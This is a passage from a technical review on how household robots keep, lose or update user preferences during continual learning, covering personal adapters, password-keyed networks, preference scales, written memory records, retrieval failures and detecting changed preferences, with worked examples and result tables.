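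3. trains the new skills, and fine-tunes any old ones that received new segments;
4. trains a controller that chooses which skill to use and gives it a subgoal.

LOTUS also keeps five demonstrations of each task for replay. Zhu's dissertation gives the full NBT results, in percentage points:

| Method | Object suite | Goal suite | 50 kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning, one network | 63 | 70 | 90 |
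| LOTUS without replay | 60 | 73 | 87 |
| Replay, one network | 24 | 36 | 49 |
| LOTUS | 11 | 30 | 43 |

Without replay, the library forgot roughly as much as a single network. It mainly helped with learning new tasks. When Wan and colleagues stopped it from growing, success on new tasks fell by 13 points, while forgetting rose by only 3. A later system, *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, combines a short-term and a long-term LoRA pathway and also relies on replay.

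These results all concern skills, and a library like this might handle preferences worse. LOTUS pools the image features from all the frames in a segment, so the pooled features are probably similar whether a mug is carried slowly or quickly along the same path. LOTUS could then assign fast demonstrations from the dishwasher lessons to the skill that holds the family's slow version, and fine-tune that skill on them.

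### A password for each user

Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, designed PRoP to stop one user of a robot from discovering another's preferences. One network serves everybody, and each user has a *key*, such as a password, that changes how it behaves. A small encoder turns the key into a list of numbers δ between −1 and 1, one for each feature that enters a layer. The layer then computes

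z′ = f(W diag(δ) z + b),

where z is the layer's input, W and b are its weights, f is its usual nonlinear function, and diag(δ) multiplies each feature by its own number. Suppose that two features have the values 2 and 3 and that both weights are 1. The layer would normally add them to get 5. With δ = (0.5, −1), the sum becomes 1 − 3 = −2. If nobody enters a key, the robot skips the multiplication and should behave as it did before anyone personalised it.

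The robot must also learn to keep its original behaviour when someone enters a wrong key. Training therefore pairs valid keys with the personal behaviour, and pairs random keys, nearly correct keys and missing keys with the original behaviour. This training requires access to the objective and loss used to train the original policy, which a manufacturer would have but a family wouldn't.

In the simulated tests, the personal behaviour was either moving to a spot offset from the usual target or shifting the label on a handwritten digit. Over 100 runs, PRoP generally did better than both an autoencoder and an ordinary network that received the key as an extra input, but it only matched the ordinary network on the simplest movement task. Moving to a different spot changes the goal of the task, so these tests provide little evidence about preferences.

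In a study with 12 people, each participant chose a password and ordered a sandwich, which a real robot arm assembled in a mock kitchen. The researchers ran every method with the participant's key, a random key and a key that differed from the participant's by one bit. PRoP had the best average score for matching orders to keys and leaked the fewest orders to the wrong keys. With so few participants, only some of these differences were statistically significant.

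Christie and colleagues also tested how many users one network can hold. Each simulated user wanted a different relabelling of the ten digits, and the network stayed the same size. Performance was stable up to about 16 users, then declined steadily up to 512. But the network was trained on all the users together, and the paper doesn't report adding them one after another, so the result doesn't show whether the first user's preferences survive when a seventeenth joins.

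PRoP may forget earlier users if new ones are added one at a time, because it doesn't freeze the shared weights. When it trains on one new user, it also trains the robot to keep its original behaviour with every other key. If the grandson joins after the grandmother and the manufacturer trains only on his key, hers is treated as unrecognised, and the robot could return to its original behaviour when she logs in. Training on her lessons again alongside his should prevent that, but then the protection comes from replay.

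### A preference as a point on a scale

*TacStyle* reduces a preference to a single number. During training, an encoder takes in a whole demonstration and gives it a value z, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration from z and the robot's sensor readings. An extra term in the loss,

(|z_i − z_j| − β · d_ij)²,

makes the gap between two values proportional to d_ij, the average distance between the two movements. (Training also sets the scale β.) Once the robot is in use, a language model reads the user's request and picks z. It knows only what the two ends of the scale mean, such as "gentle" and "firm", and has rules for the rest. For "slightly more", it moves 10 to 20% of the way along the scale. If 0 is gentle and 1 is firm, a user who finds 0.5 a little too firm would get something between 0.3 and 0.4.

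The experiments test preferences rather than skills. In one, a simulated arm wipes a table, with 30 demonstrations at five levels of pressure. In the other, a real arm and a person fold a T-shirt together, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. TacStyle came closest to the requested styles, including ones between those in the demonstrations. A policy that took the words as direct input did about as well only when every style in its training data had a label. When the request "a bit more loosely than before" was repeated several times, TacStyle kept loosening the fold, while the other policy settled on one tightness. A language model wrote all the requests, so real users might get worse results.

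A new user adds only a number and no new weights, so their lessons have nothing to overwrite. But the effect of a value like 0.3 depends on the policy that learned the scale. If the dishwasher lessons change that policy, 0.3 could start to produce a firmer wipe, and the settings of everyone in the house would shift at once. TacStyle's experiments include no later training, so they can't show how likely this is. The scale also has only one dimension, so it can't record which way a handle should face or represent "firmly but slowly", and *LIBERO-PeRM* found that even preferences with full demonstrations combined poorly.

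### Choosing the right module

A frozen module is useful only if the robot loads it at the right time. CLARE pairs its adapters with small networks that learn to reconstruct the internal features from particular tasks. In each layer, the robot uses the adapter paired with the network that best reconstructs the current features. This worked for 40 simulated tasks in a row, without anyone telling the robot which task it was doing.

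Those tasks differed in their objects, layouts or instructions. But the grandmother and her grandson might give the same instruction about the same mug in the same kitchen, so the features would hardly differ. The robot would have to recognise the person by face, voice or password, and each of these can fail. With PRoP, one mistyped character in the password gives the grandmother the ordinary policy, which would look the same to her as forgetting.

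A component that chooses between modules can also forget if it keeps learning. *LiMoDE* (2026) warns that continued updates can make this component pick the wrong skill modules. To prevent this, the method stores old choices and trains on them again, which takes far less space than storing demonstrations. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which concerns models that link movement and text, uses a general module when no other module fits the input well enough. For a household robot, this would mean returning to its standard behavior. Ignoring a user's preference in this way could be dangerous near a toddler, though it hardly matters for mug handles.

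Personal modules are a poor place for safety rules. If the parents' module holds the rule about slowing down near the toddler, the robot could speed past the child when the grandson is giving orders. The rule has to apply no matter who is giving orders, so it belongs either in the shared network, where later training can erase it, or in the fixed controller.

### What separate modules can't share

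Keeping preferences in separate modules stops harmful lessons from spreading, but it also stops useful ones. *SEES* (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of three pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two related tasks. The adapters improved performance on the tasks they were trained on but, on average, didn't help with the related ones. If a grandmother has taught her home robot to handle cups gently, her husband might still have to teach it the same preference from scratch.

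One response is to let a new module draw on old ones. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) mixes earlier adapters into each new task. In the comparison by Römer and colleagues, the method forgot little, with an NBT between 0 and 7, but its success rate just after learning was 55 to 68%, compared with 75 to 90% for CLARE. The figures come from different papers, so differences in the base policies may explain part of the gap.

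Merging finished modules into one works less well. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) combined separately trained adapters for 18 simulated tasks and got an average success rate of 17.0%. The rate rose to 52.8% when all the adapters had kept the same conversion between the network's internal features and the robot's actions.

If designers can't merge modules, the number of modules keeps growing, but for a family this is probably the smallest problem. CLARE's memory use rose by about 2% per task. At that rate, a separate module for each of the 37 preferences in *LIBERO-PeRM* would increase memory use by about 74%, and one module for each member of the household would add far less. Römer and colleagues also cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16 by adding them only where a task looked new to the network, which lowered the success rate slightly.

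### When the shared network changes

An adapter is a correction to one particular network. In the hallway example, the grandmother's module learned (−0.5, −0.5) on top of shared weights of (0, 0). Suppose the manufacturer ships an update trained to favor fast movement in an empty room, so the shared weights become (1, 0). Her module hasn't changed, but the total is now (0.5, −0.5), and moving fast near her scores 0 instead of −1.

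The measurements of this problem come from language and image models, not robots. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring it for preferences. It studied phone-sized language models that learn how a person likes to tag films, using data from 19 users with 92 to 251 films each. In one test, the new base model kept the old one's structure and changed only its weights, so every personal adapter loaded without an error. Accuracy still fell by 7.2 points on average, and it fell for 18 of the 19 users. The new model mistagged 23% of the films that the old one had tagged correctly. Average accuracy fell by less than that because the new model also correctly tagged some films that the old one had got wrong.

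Larger upgrades changed the number and type of layers, so the old adapters no longer fit. Users who had to fall back on the vendor's general adapter lost 12.1 points with one model and 15.4 with another.

An adapter that no longer matches its base model may still contain most of what it learned. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put old task adapters on updated versions of a LLaMA language model and found that they did worse than on the original but better than no adapter. The version with the most additional training worked best with the old adapter, so the size of the update did not reliably predict the damage. After a different update, adding the adapter to the new model unchanged gave 35.6% accuracy on a text-classification test. Strengthening the adapter by a factor of 1.9 and scaling the update down to 0.6 times its original size raised this to 77.2%. *LoRA-X* (2025) found a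 similar effect in image generators, where an ordinary adapter lost its visual style when moved to another model, but an adapter restricted to features already in the base model kept its style.

A version of this problem can occur without any update from the manufacturer. Römer and colleagues point out that a later task may add an adapter to an early layer. If the robot then uses that adapter on an old task, the old adapters in deeper layers receive features they weren't trained on, and the task can fail even though those adapters' weights haven't changed. CLARE avoids this by learning which early adapter goes with each task.

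The manufacturer could retrain every module after an update. Xu and colleagues estimate that this would take 8,000 hours of processor time for 2,000 adapters, at four hours each. Retraining would also require the users' original lessons, but Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement by using distillation.

The phone saves the old personal model's answers on stored film descriptions, then unloads that model and trains an adapter for the new one to match them. This training doesn't need the tags the user chose. On film tagging, the method kept the old accuracy through all three larger upgrades and the smaller one. One upgrade took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery. If no descriptions were stored, the phone could use public ones or ones the new model made up. These recovered much of the accuracy, but usually less than stored descriptions did.

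A robot could do the same with stored camera images, much as *CIDER* used its old policy as a teacher, but the result would depend on which images it used. In the hallway example, the old model with the grandmother's module scores fast movement in an empty room at −0.5, so copying its scores in every situation would bring back her preference and cancel the update. Copying them only where she is present would restore the −1 near her, but the empty room would still score 0 instead of the 1 learned in the update.

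Before releasing an update, a manufacturer should therefore test it with existing personal modules and count the preferences the robot no longer follows. The average score could improve even if the robot now turns the grandmother's mugs to face the wall, against her preference.

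## Can preferences be stored outside the network?

A preference can be stored outside the network as a written note, such as "grandmother: mug handles outward". Unlike a personal adapter, which can stop working when the network beneath it changes, a note works with any network that can read it. New training can't overwrite the notes, but the robot can still fail to find the right one, misread it or be unable to carry it out. Researchers have tested finding and using such notes, but mostly for preferences about which object to use and where to put it.

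### From a remark to a movement

Suppose the grandmother tells the robot that her hand is stiff and she needs the mug handles to face outward. A preference memory would typically work like this:

1. The robot records what she said, who she is and when the request applies.
2. When someone asks it to put the mugs away, it searches the record for relevant entries.
3. It adds those entries to the prompt of a planner, usually a language model that breaks the request into steps.
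4. The policy carries out each step, and any new correction goes into the record.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* writes the system's behaviour as π(a | s, h, p), where the action *a* depends on the situation *s*, the system's working context *h* and the user's preferences *p*. Fine-tuning changes π, so the behaviour can change even if *p* stays the same.

All four steps also have to work. If each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would honour the preference about 81% of the time.

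A record has practical advantages over weights because the family can read it, correct it and delete a former user's entries. The student who forgot which object they had named "Tom" could have looked it up in a record.

### What an early home robot stored

In *Interactive Continual Learning Architecture for Long-Term Personalization of Home Service Robots*, Ayub, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2024) built a memory for a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Over two months in a laboratory, they taught it 20 household objects and two home contexts, a kitchen and an office. They played the users themselves and showed the robot only 5 to 10 images of each object.

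The robot's memory held numbers rather than sentences. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into a list of features, and the robot grouped similar lists into clusters. If a new image was close enough to an existing cluster for that object, the robot moved the cluster's centre slightly:

c ← (n·c + x) / (n + 1),

where *c* is the centre, *n* is the number of images already in the cluster and *x* is the new image's features. Otherwise it started a new cluster. Learning about a fork therefore left the clusters for a cup untouched. The robot remembered contexts in a similar way, by the objects it saw there and their location.

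The paper claims that the robot learned without catastrophic forgetting, although its success at fetching objects fell from 80% to 56% over ten teaching sessions and its object recognition fell from 100% to 73%. The claim is based on a comparison with a version that learned everything at once, whose success rate at fetching was only 6.1 percentage points higher. Much of the decline probably came from having more objects to tell apart. A fork can become harder to recognise once the robot has also learned spoons, even if its stored features for forks haven't changed.

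That comparison is fairly weak because it is based on about 25 attempts after the tenth session and 15 by the version that learned everything at once. The paper also doesn't report separate results for the objects taught first, which would have shown more directly whether the robot forgot them.

Some forgetting was deliberate. The robot's memory of an object lost half its strength in about a month unless the robot kept encountering that object. This helped when objects moved. Without fading, the robot visited old locations first and took about 130 seconds per fetch instead of 97. But the same setting would work badly for preferences that rarely come up, such as how to handle the good glasses a family uses only at Christmas.

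These experiments tested knowledge of objects and places, which could support a preference such as "use the blue shelf". They did not test preferences about how a task is done, or whether the robot forgets movement skills. The robot moved its arm with a conventional motion planner, so it had no learned movement policy that later learning could degrade.

### An entry the robot never retrieves

A record that grows for years won't fit into every prompt, so the robot has to select from it. A common method uses a network to turn each entry and the current request into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and then compares them:

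similarity = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖),

where *q* is the embedding of the request and *e* is the embedding of an entry. Texts about similar subjects usually score higher. The difficulty is that a preference can matter to a request without resembling it.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software assistants that order food and book travel for simulated users. One user asked for a Cantonese dessert soup. Her history showed that she loved durian and wanted deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3. The assistant searched her history for text resembling the request and found her love of durian but not her rule about ratings. It ordered durian soup from a shop rated 4.0, without checking the rating.

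Another version of the assistant kept a consolidated summary. Whenever new records arrived, a language model rewrote the summary to merge them in, and the whole summary then went into the prompt. The summary listed the minimum rating as a firm condition, and the assistant ordered the same kind of soup from a shop rated 5.0.

| | Plain retrieval | Consolidated summary |
|---|---|---|
| What the system keeps | Original records, cut into pieces of up to 512 tokens (word fragments) | One summary of about 4,096 tokens at most |
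| What happens to new records | The system adds them unchanged | A language model merges them into the summary |
| What reaches the prompt | Up to eight pieces that resemble the request | The whole summary |
| How a preference gets lost | The search misses it | A rewrite drops or distorts it |

Over this user's 20 tasks, the summary scored 0.18 higher than retrieval on a scale from 0 to 1, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to entries that were stored but not retrieved. Her case, which they chose to illustrate how the methods diverge, isn't typical. Across all users, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.454 with summaries and 0.430 with retrieval.

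Preferences can also be lost from a summary without anyone retraining the network. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a particular entry, that entry has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. A robot that updated its summary every night could lose the rule about mug handles within a few months. If it also kept the original records, it could rebuild the summary.

For the household robot, the most worrying failure is missing a safety rule that doesn't resemble the request. A search for "unload the shopping" could easily return entries about cupboards and eggs instead of "slow down near the toddler". Safety rules like this one should go into every prompt.

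### Having the entry but not using it

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested what happens after the right entry reaches the planner. A simulated Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, rearranged objects in 12 home scenes. It did each task twice, with the same scene and goal but different instructions.

In the first stage, the instruction contained everything the robot needed. For example, the user might ask it to bring the cup and dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and explain that this was their dinner setup. The robot saved the instruction and a log of its own reasoning, actions and observations. In the second stage, the user asked only for the dinner setup, so the robot had to consult its memory to work out the goal. When a task depended on identifying a particular object, the researchers put a similar one nearby, such as a red cup next to the user's blue one.

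The robot received five past episodes with each request, and the researchers made sure that the relevant one was always among them. They also gave it perfect perception and motor skills. The drop between the two stages therefore mostly reflects how well the language model used what it had in front of it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Planner | Full instruction | Needs one memory | Needs two memories |
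|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0 | 67.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 35.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.2 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

With one memory, success fell by between 9.9 points for GPT-4o and 33.5 points for the smaller Llama model. The paper's text states that every model's success fell by more than 20%, but its figures for GPT-4o contradict this. GPT-4o's result may also be too favorable, because the researchers used GPT-4o to screen the tasks and removed 31 that it failed five times in a row.

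The planners' performance dropped only slightly when they had to remember what an object meant to the user, such as which cup was a favourite. It dropped much more on routines and arrangements, which involve several objects and places, sometimes in a particular order. The planners often fell back on common sense instead of the user's preference. When one user asked for a playtime setup, the robot put the toys on a table, although its memory listed the bench as their place.

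Some of the routines were odd, which probably made this worse. GPT-4o had generated them to fit existing tasks, and one required the robot to put a candle on a chair before putting it on a table. A real family's habits may be easier to guess, but there is little need to store preferences that anyone could guess.

Success rates fall sharply on tasks that need two memories, partly because these tasks require twice as much. A planner that succeeds 85.1% of the time on one request would complete two independent requests about 72% of the time. GPT-4o completed 63.9%, a difference of about three tasks out of 36. Most of the other planners were also close to the rate this calculation predicts. The exception is the larger Llama model, which completed only 8.3% compared with a predicted 44% or so, so it does seem to have had trouble combining memories.

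The planners were better at identifying relevant personal knowledge than at using it to complete tasks. When given five episodes and asked which personal knowledge the request needed, Qwen 2.5 72B answered correctly 94% of the time, but it completed only 67% of the tasks. Giving the planners more episodes lowered their success rate, even though the right episode was always included. Four students who used the same memories completed all 20 tasks they tried, so the memories contained enough information.

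In a separate test without the guarantee, a search for the three most similar episodes missed the right one 13.9% of the time, and a search for five missed it 3.5% of the time. Those rates would probably be higher in a real home, because the search covered only episodes from the same scene, about 17 on average (201 episodes in 12 scenes). Better searching didn't reliably help. With five episodes, re-ranking the search results cut Qwen's misses from 3.5% to 2.1%, but its success rate fell from 70.0% to 64.1%. The researchers suspect that re-ranking brought in more episodes that looked relevant but weren't.

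A separate user profile, which links each user to their objects and routines and stores the order of the steps, worked better. Adding it to the past episodes improved results for all four planners tested, especially on routines. But in 5 of 20 cases, a new phrase for a familiar thing created duplicate entries, such as "mouse pad" and "mouse mat". A later correction might then change only one of them.

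All six planners date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study also involved no training between the stages, so the failures aren't catastrophic forgetting, though they would look the same to the family.

### Notes that a robot can't carry out

A preference such as "Use the blue shelf" is easy to store in a record because a planner can apply it by changing the destination and leaving the rest of the movement the same. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, the planner's command for putting something down specifies the object, the surface and, if needed, a neighbouring object, but not speed, force or the direction of a handle. If a user asked this robot to put her mug down gently, the planner could store the request, retrieve it and interpret it correctly, but could not include it in the command.

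A VLA removes that obstacle because it accepts any sentence, but it must still translate the sentence into suitable movements. "Grip firmly", for example, must become a force that suits a wet glass. For a smooth handover, the robot must sense when the other person has taken hold and let go at that moment. A note can't specify this for every handover, so the policy must have learned it. Even a firmness setting from *TacStyle* depends on the policy that interprets it.

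Current policies are weak at following stated preferences. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and finds that models are consistently limited in following the second kind, even when they are built to follow instructions better. This agrees with π0.5's tendency to ignore stated preferences. The paper suggests that VLAs may learn to use language mainly to identify the task.

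The trouble may be that policies register the words but give them little influence over the robot's actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction, sometimes to a different valid target and sometimes to an unrelated sentence. The policies' internal action predictions responded to the change, but the instruction contributed only weakly to the final action. The tests concerned which task to do, so they don't show whether words such as "gently" have more or less influence.

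Training on more detailed instructions could help robots use recorded preferences. In *FineVLA* (2026), policies trained with descriptions of how each movement should go had completion rates on simulated tasks 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points higher than policies trained with the goal alone. The added detail therefore did not distract these policies from their tasks.

Some preferences about manner can bypass the policy. If the record gives a top speed of 0.3 metres per second near the toddler, the robot can send that number straight to its fixed controller. It can't do the same with a preference for smooth handovers, because no such number describes a smooth handover.

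### How the record can survive while the behaviour disappears

A policy with two weights shows how fine-tuning could separate the two. Let its speed in metres per second be

v = w₀ + w₁m,

where m is 1 if the prompt includes "slowly" and 0 if it doesn't. With the weights (1.0, −0.7), the robot normally moves at 1.0 and slows to 0.3 when the memory adds the word. The family then trains it on dishwasher demonstrations, using gradient descent as before.

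| Training | Weights (w₀, w₁) | Speed without "slowly" | Speed with "slowly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dishwasher lessons | (1.0, −0.7) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Demonstrations at 1.4, prompts without the word | (1.4, −0.7) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Demonstrations at 1.0, prompts with the word | (1.35, −0.35) | 1.35 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the demonstrator moves briskly and the prompts don't mention speed. Training raises the robot's normal speed. The word still slows the robot by the same amount, but the robot now moves more than twice as fast as it did when given that word before training.

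In the second case, the memory helps cause the damage. It adds "slowly" to every prompt, including those saved with the dishwasher demonstrations, while the person demonstrating moves at normal speed. Each example then teaches the policy that "slowly" means a speed of 1.0. Removing the word from those prompts would have prevented this, since the policy already moved at 1.0 without it. A robot that learns from its own logs should therefore attach a preference to a demonstration only if the demonstration matches it.

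A real VLA has far more weights and might keep the meaning of "slowly" separate from dishwasher loading. But ordinary task training often requires little use of the instructions, because the scene almost always reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA on camera images alone, and it completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that also received the instructions. Further training on such data could plausibly weaken a policy's response to a retrieved preference, but *LangForce* didn't test whether a policy that once followed instructions stops doing so.

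No known study fine-tunes a robot's policy while holding its preference record fixed and then checks whether the robot still acts on the record. The memory experiments keep the policy or skills fixed, and the fine-tuning experiments mostly measure skills. OpenVLA is worse at recognising symbols than its parent model, which is related evidence, but it concerns what the robot recognises and not how it moves.

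Until someone runs that experiment, a robot's logs could at least narrow down the cause of a failure. If the entry is missing from the prompt, the search or the summary failed. If the entry reached the planner but not the instruction to the policy, the planner left it out. If the policy received "slowly" and drove past the toddler at full speed, the family needs to retrain the policy, and rewriting the note won't help. Without those logs, they might see the rule about the toddler unchanged in the record and assume that the robot still follows it.

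## How can a robot tell a changed preference from a forgotten one?

Replay, penalties, frozen modules and written records all preserve what a robot learned earlier. If the user has since changed her mind, they preserve the wrong behaviour. Suppose the grandmother's hand recovers and she now wants the mug handles facing inward so that nobody knocks them. A robot that keeps turning them outward is making a mistake even though it has forgotten nothing.

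Research on changes in user preferences mostly concerns written records, and preferences about which object to choose or how an assistant should communicate. The experiments below don't test a change in how a robot should move.

### A forgetting score that penalises the right update

Suppose two robots learn "handles outward" at stage 1, a dishwasher task at stage 2, "handles inward" at stage 3 and another chore at stage 4. Every handle ends up facing either outward or inward. The table shows the share facing outward:

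| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that updates | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Robot that never updates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If researchers treat "handles outward" as a lesson to retain, the robot that updates has a negative backward transfer (NBT) of (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.53, while the robot that ignores the grandmother's new request scores a perfect 0.

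Researchers can fix this by scoring each stage against the preference that was valid at the time. The robot that updates then scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. The other scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. Forgetting is the fall in score while the preference stays the same, which is 0.1 in both periods for the robot that updates. The other robot's score doesn't fall within either period, but its score of 0.1 just after the new lesson shows that it didn't learn the change. Researchers should report both forgetting and the score just after a new lesson.

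A robot could also pass by luck. If the dishwasher lessons erase "outward" and the robot returns to a factory habit of turning handles inward, it will seem to have learned the grandmother's new preference in advance. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that guards against this. The study tested software assistants with four simulated users, each of whom changed five preferences over four months, such as whether the assistant should ask before acting. An assistant gets credit for a changed preference only if it chooses correctly both before and after the change, so a fixed habit gets no credit.

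Assistants that kept a file of notes scored 25.4% on average, compared with 11.2% for assistants with no memory and 98.3% for those told the current preference. But the later test came at the end of the four months, so a failure could mean that the assistant never learned the change, or that it learned the change and then lost it. An extra test right after the change would show which had happened.

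### Asking first and accepting corrections afterwards

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, a robot keeps a written estimate of the user's preferences. The robot can detect when this estimate is incomplete, but it can't tell from its own notes when the estimate is out of date because the user's hidden preferences have changed. The paper counts an error whenever the robot's action differs from the best one under the user's true preferences at that time.

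The paper's method, PAHF, works in a loop:

1. Search the user's notes for anything relevant to the request.
2. If the request is still ambiguous, ask the user a question and save the answer.
3. Act.
4. If the user objects, rewrite the most similar note, or add a new one if nothing is similar enough.

The paper proves that questions can't replace corrections. Suppose the robot shelves one mug a day for 100 days, and the grandmother's preference changes from outward to inward on a random day. The robot's notes seem complete, so it never asks. The chance that her preference has changed by day t is t/100. Without corrections, the robot's best plan is to start placing mugs inward halfway through, which still gets about 25 mugs wrong on average. If she corrects its first mistake, it gets only one wrong.

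This result assumes that the user corrects every mistake and that each correction reveals the right answer. Real users may be less helpful, since most participants in Ayub and colleagues' study never retaught an object from an earlier session. If the grandmother corrects one mistake in five, the robot will make five mistakes on average before it updates.

The researchers tested PAHF on household requests from 40 simulated users, with 30 requests per user in each phase. The robot had to choose the right object or place, so these are user-profile preferences, and the scores say nothing about movement skills. After the first test, the researchers inverted the users' preferences. Someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. The robot then had a second learning phase, followed by a test without feedback. These are the success rates, in percent:

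| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 |

The version that could only ask questions scored 9 points below the version with no memory. Once it had a note, it rarely asked again, so it kept acting on old information. Outdated notes can still be better than none. In a separate online shopping test, the questions-only version scored 56.0% after the change, compared with 27.0% without memory.

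Corrections accounted for nearly all of the improvement after the change. Adding questions raised success by only half a point, which is within the reported error. (The paper's text gives a wider gap, but that gap is based on figures from before the change.) Questions mainly helped the robot avoid mistakes while it was first learning about a user.

The version without memory also improved after the change, so the new preferences were probably easier to guess. PAHF's lead over it shrank from 38 points to 24. Because each user's preferences changed together, the test doesn't show whether revising one note damages others that should stay the same.

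### What a correction can reveal

PAHF changes its notes after a correction without working out whether the user changed her mind or the robot made a mistake. A household robot could often tell the difference by comparing the correction with a dated record and a log of its own actions. Suppose the record contains "handles outward":

| What the robot did | What the grandmother asks for | Likely explanation |
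|---|---|---|
| Turned the handle outward | Inward | She changed her mind, or wants an exception |
| Turned the handle inward | Outward | The robot forgot the preference or failed to carry it out |
| Turned the handle inward | Nothing | She changed her mind, didn't notice or gave up correcting it |

A robot that stores preferences only in its weights can't make this comparison. It receives an unexpected correction in both of the first two cases.

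Even with a record, the robot has to distinguish a lasting change from an exception. *CarryOn* instructs its planner to save lasting preferences and leave temporary requests in the current conversation. A second program reviews the dialogue afterwards for anything the planner missed. If the wording is unclear, the robot can ask, "From now on, or just today?"

The robot may also need to ask where the change applies. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, some users wanted different behaviour at work and at home. Assistants with a notes file carried one setting over to the other context in 27% of these cases. The household robot could make the same mistake if the grandmother wants handles inward in the cupboard but still outward on the table.

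Another approach is to wait for several consistent requests. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a short-term average of a user's behaviour with a long-term one, and treats a large gap as a sign of change. For example, each request for "outward" could count as 1 and each request for "inward" as 0. After months of "outward", both averages would be 1. If the short-term average covers the last three requests, and the long-term average gives each new request a weight of 10%, the gap would be 0.23 after one request for "inward", 0.48 after two and 0.73 after three. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would update after the third.

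These averages must use the grandmother's requests, not the robot's actions. Otherwise, a robot that forgot the preference and turned three handles inward would conclude that she had changed her mind.

### Changes that nobody states

The grandmother might mention that an operation cured her stiff hand but say nothing about mugs. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on changes like this. Each simulated user talked to an assistant for six months, and life events changed some of their preferences. The model then had to choose from five replies the one that suited the user's current preferences.

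The best model got 52.8% right. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong options matched the old preference. On average, the models chose that option in 29.2% of their errors, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly, and all 25 models chose it more often than expected. Two newer models also took a version of the test that gave them only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, so much of their difficulty was in inferring the change rather than finding the right conversation.

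Robots also shouldn't assume that a life event has changed someone's preferences. The same researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 events were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. If that rate held for the grandmother's operation, she would probably still have her old preference. The robot could ask about the mugs once and keep turning the handles outward until she answers.

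### Should the robot delete the old preference?

When PAHF revises a note, the new text replaces the old. *CarryOn* also replaces or removes entries that the user revises or retracts. This keeps the record short, but a preference can come back, as it would if the grandmother's hand became stiff again.

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) studies a robot that searches for objects in a home where the resident is sometimes ill. Without being told about the illness, the robot has to adapt to the new routine, return to the usual one when the resident recovers, and remember the sick week in case the resident falls ill again. The robot searched better when its past sightings remained available. The paper argues that tests of robot memory should also measure what a robot has retained about a routine when that routine returns.

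A retained preference needs a label that shows whether it still applies. Chen and colleagues point out in *VitaBench 2.0* that similarity search has no way to rank outdated entries lower. *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory for software agents, keeps withdrawn preferences but marks them as retracted. In one example, an agent could recognise and avoid three rewordings of a withdrawn preference because it was still in the record. If the household robot's record listed "handles outward" as retracted, with the date and reason, the robot could ignore the entry for now and ask about it if her hand got worse.

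A robot can't keep everything. In *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026), users teach a humanoid robot what to discard. The system, H²-EMV, stores events so that the robot can answer questions such as where it left the keys. It doesn't store preferences about tasks, although what a user wants the robot to remember is itself a kind of preference.

H²-EMV arranges events in a tree, with detailed observations at the bottom and summaries higher up. Each item has an expiry time. When that time passes, a language model rates the item's relevance α and sets

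new expiry = old expiry + α · Δt,

where Δt is the default lifetime for that level of the tree, such as one day for a completed goal. With α = 0, the robot discards the item. With α = 30, it keeps a completed goal for another 30 days, and the model can also choose to keep an item indefinitely. If the user asks about something the robot has discarded and says that it mattered, the system writes a rule to keep similar events in future. The rules are in ordinary language, so people can inspect and correct them.

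The paper reports that when users asked about similar events a second time, H²-EMV's accuracy on short simulated histories rose from 20% to 34%, a relative increase of 70%. Accuracy rose from 14% to 20% on longer histories, and from 12% to 20% (6 to 10 correct answers out of 50) on recordings from a real robot, ARMAR-7. On the same recordings, a version that discarded nothing fell from 36% to 22%, so H²-EMV ended up almost as accurate with about half as many items in memory. But the researchers gave H²-EMV feedback after every question, and real users would probably give less.

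H²-EMV also leaves a placeholder that shows which period a discarded item covered. A preference record could do the same. If the robot discarded the details of the grandmother's old rule, the placeholder would still show that a rule had existed, so the robot could ask her about it instead of assuming she never had one.

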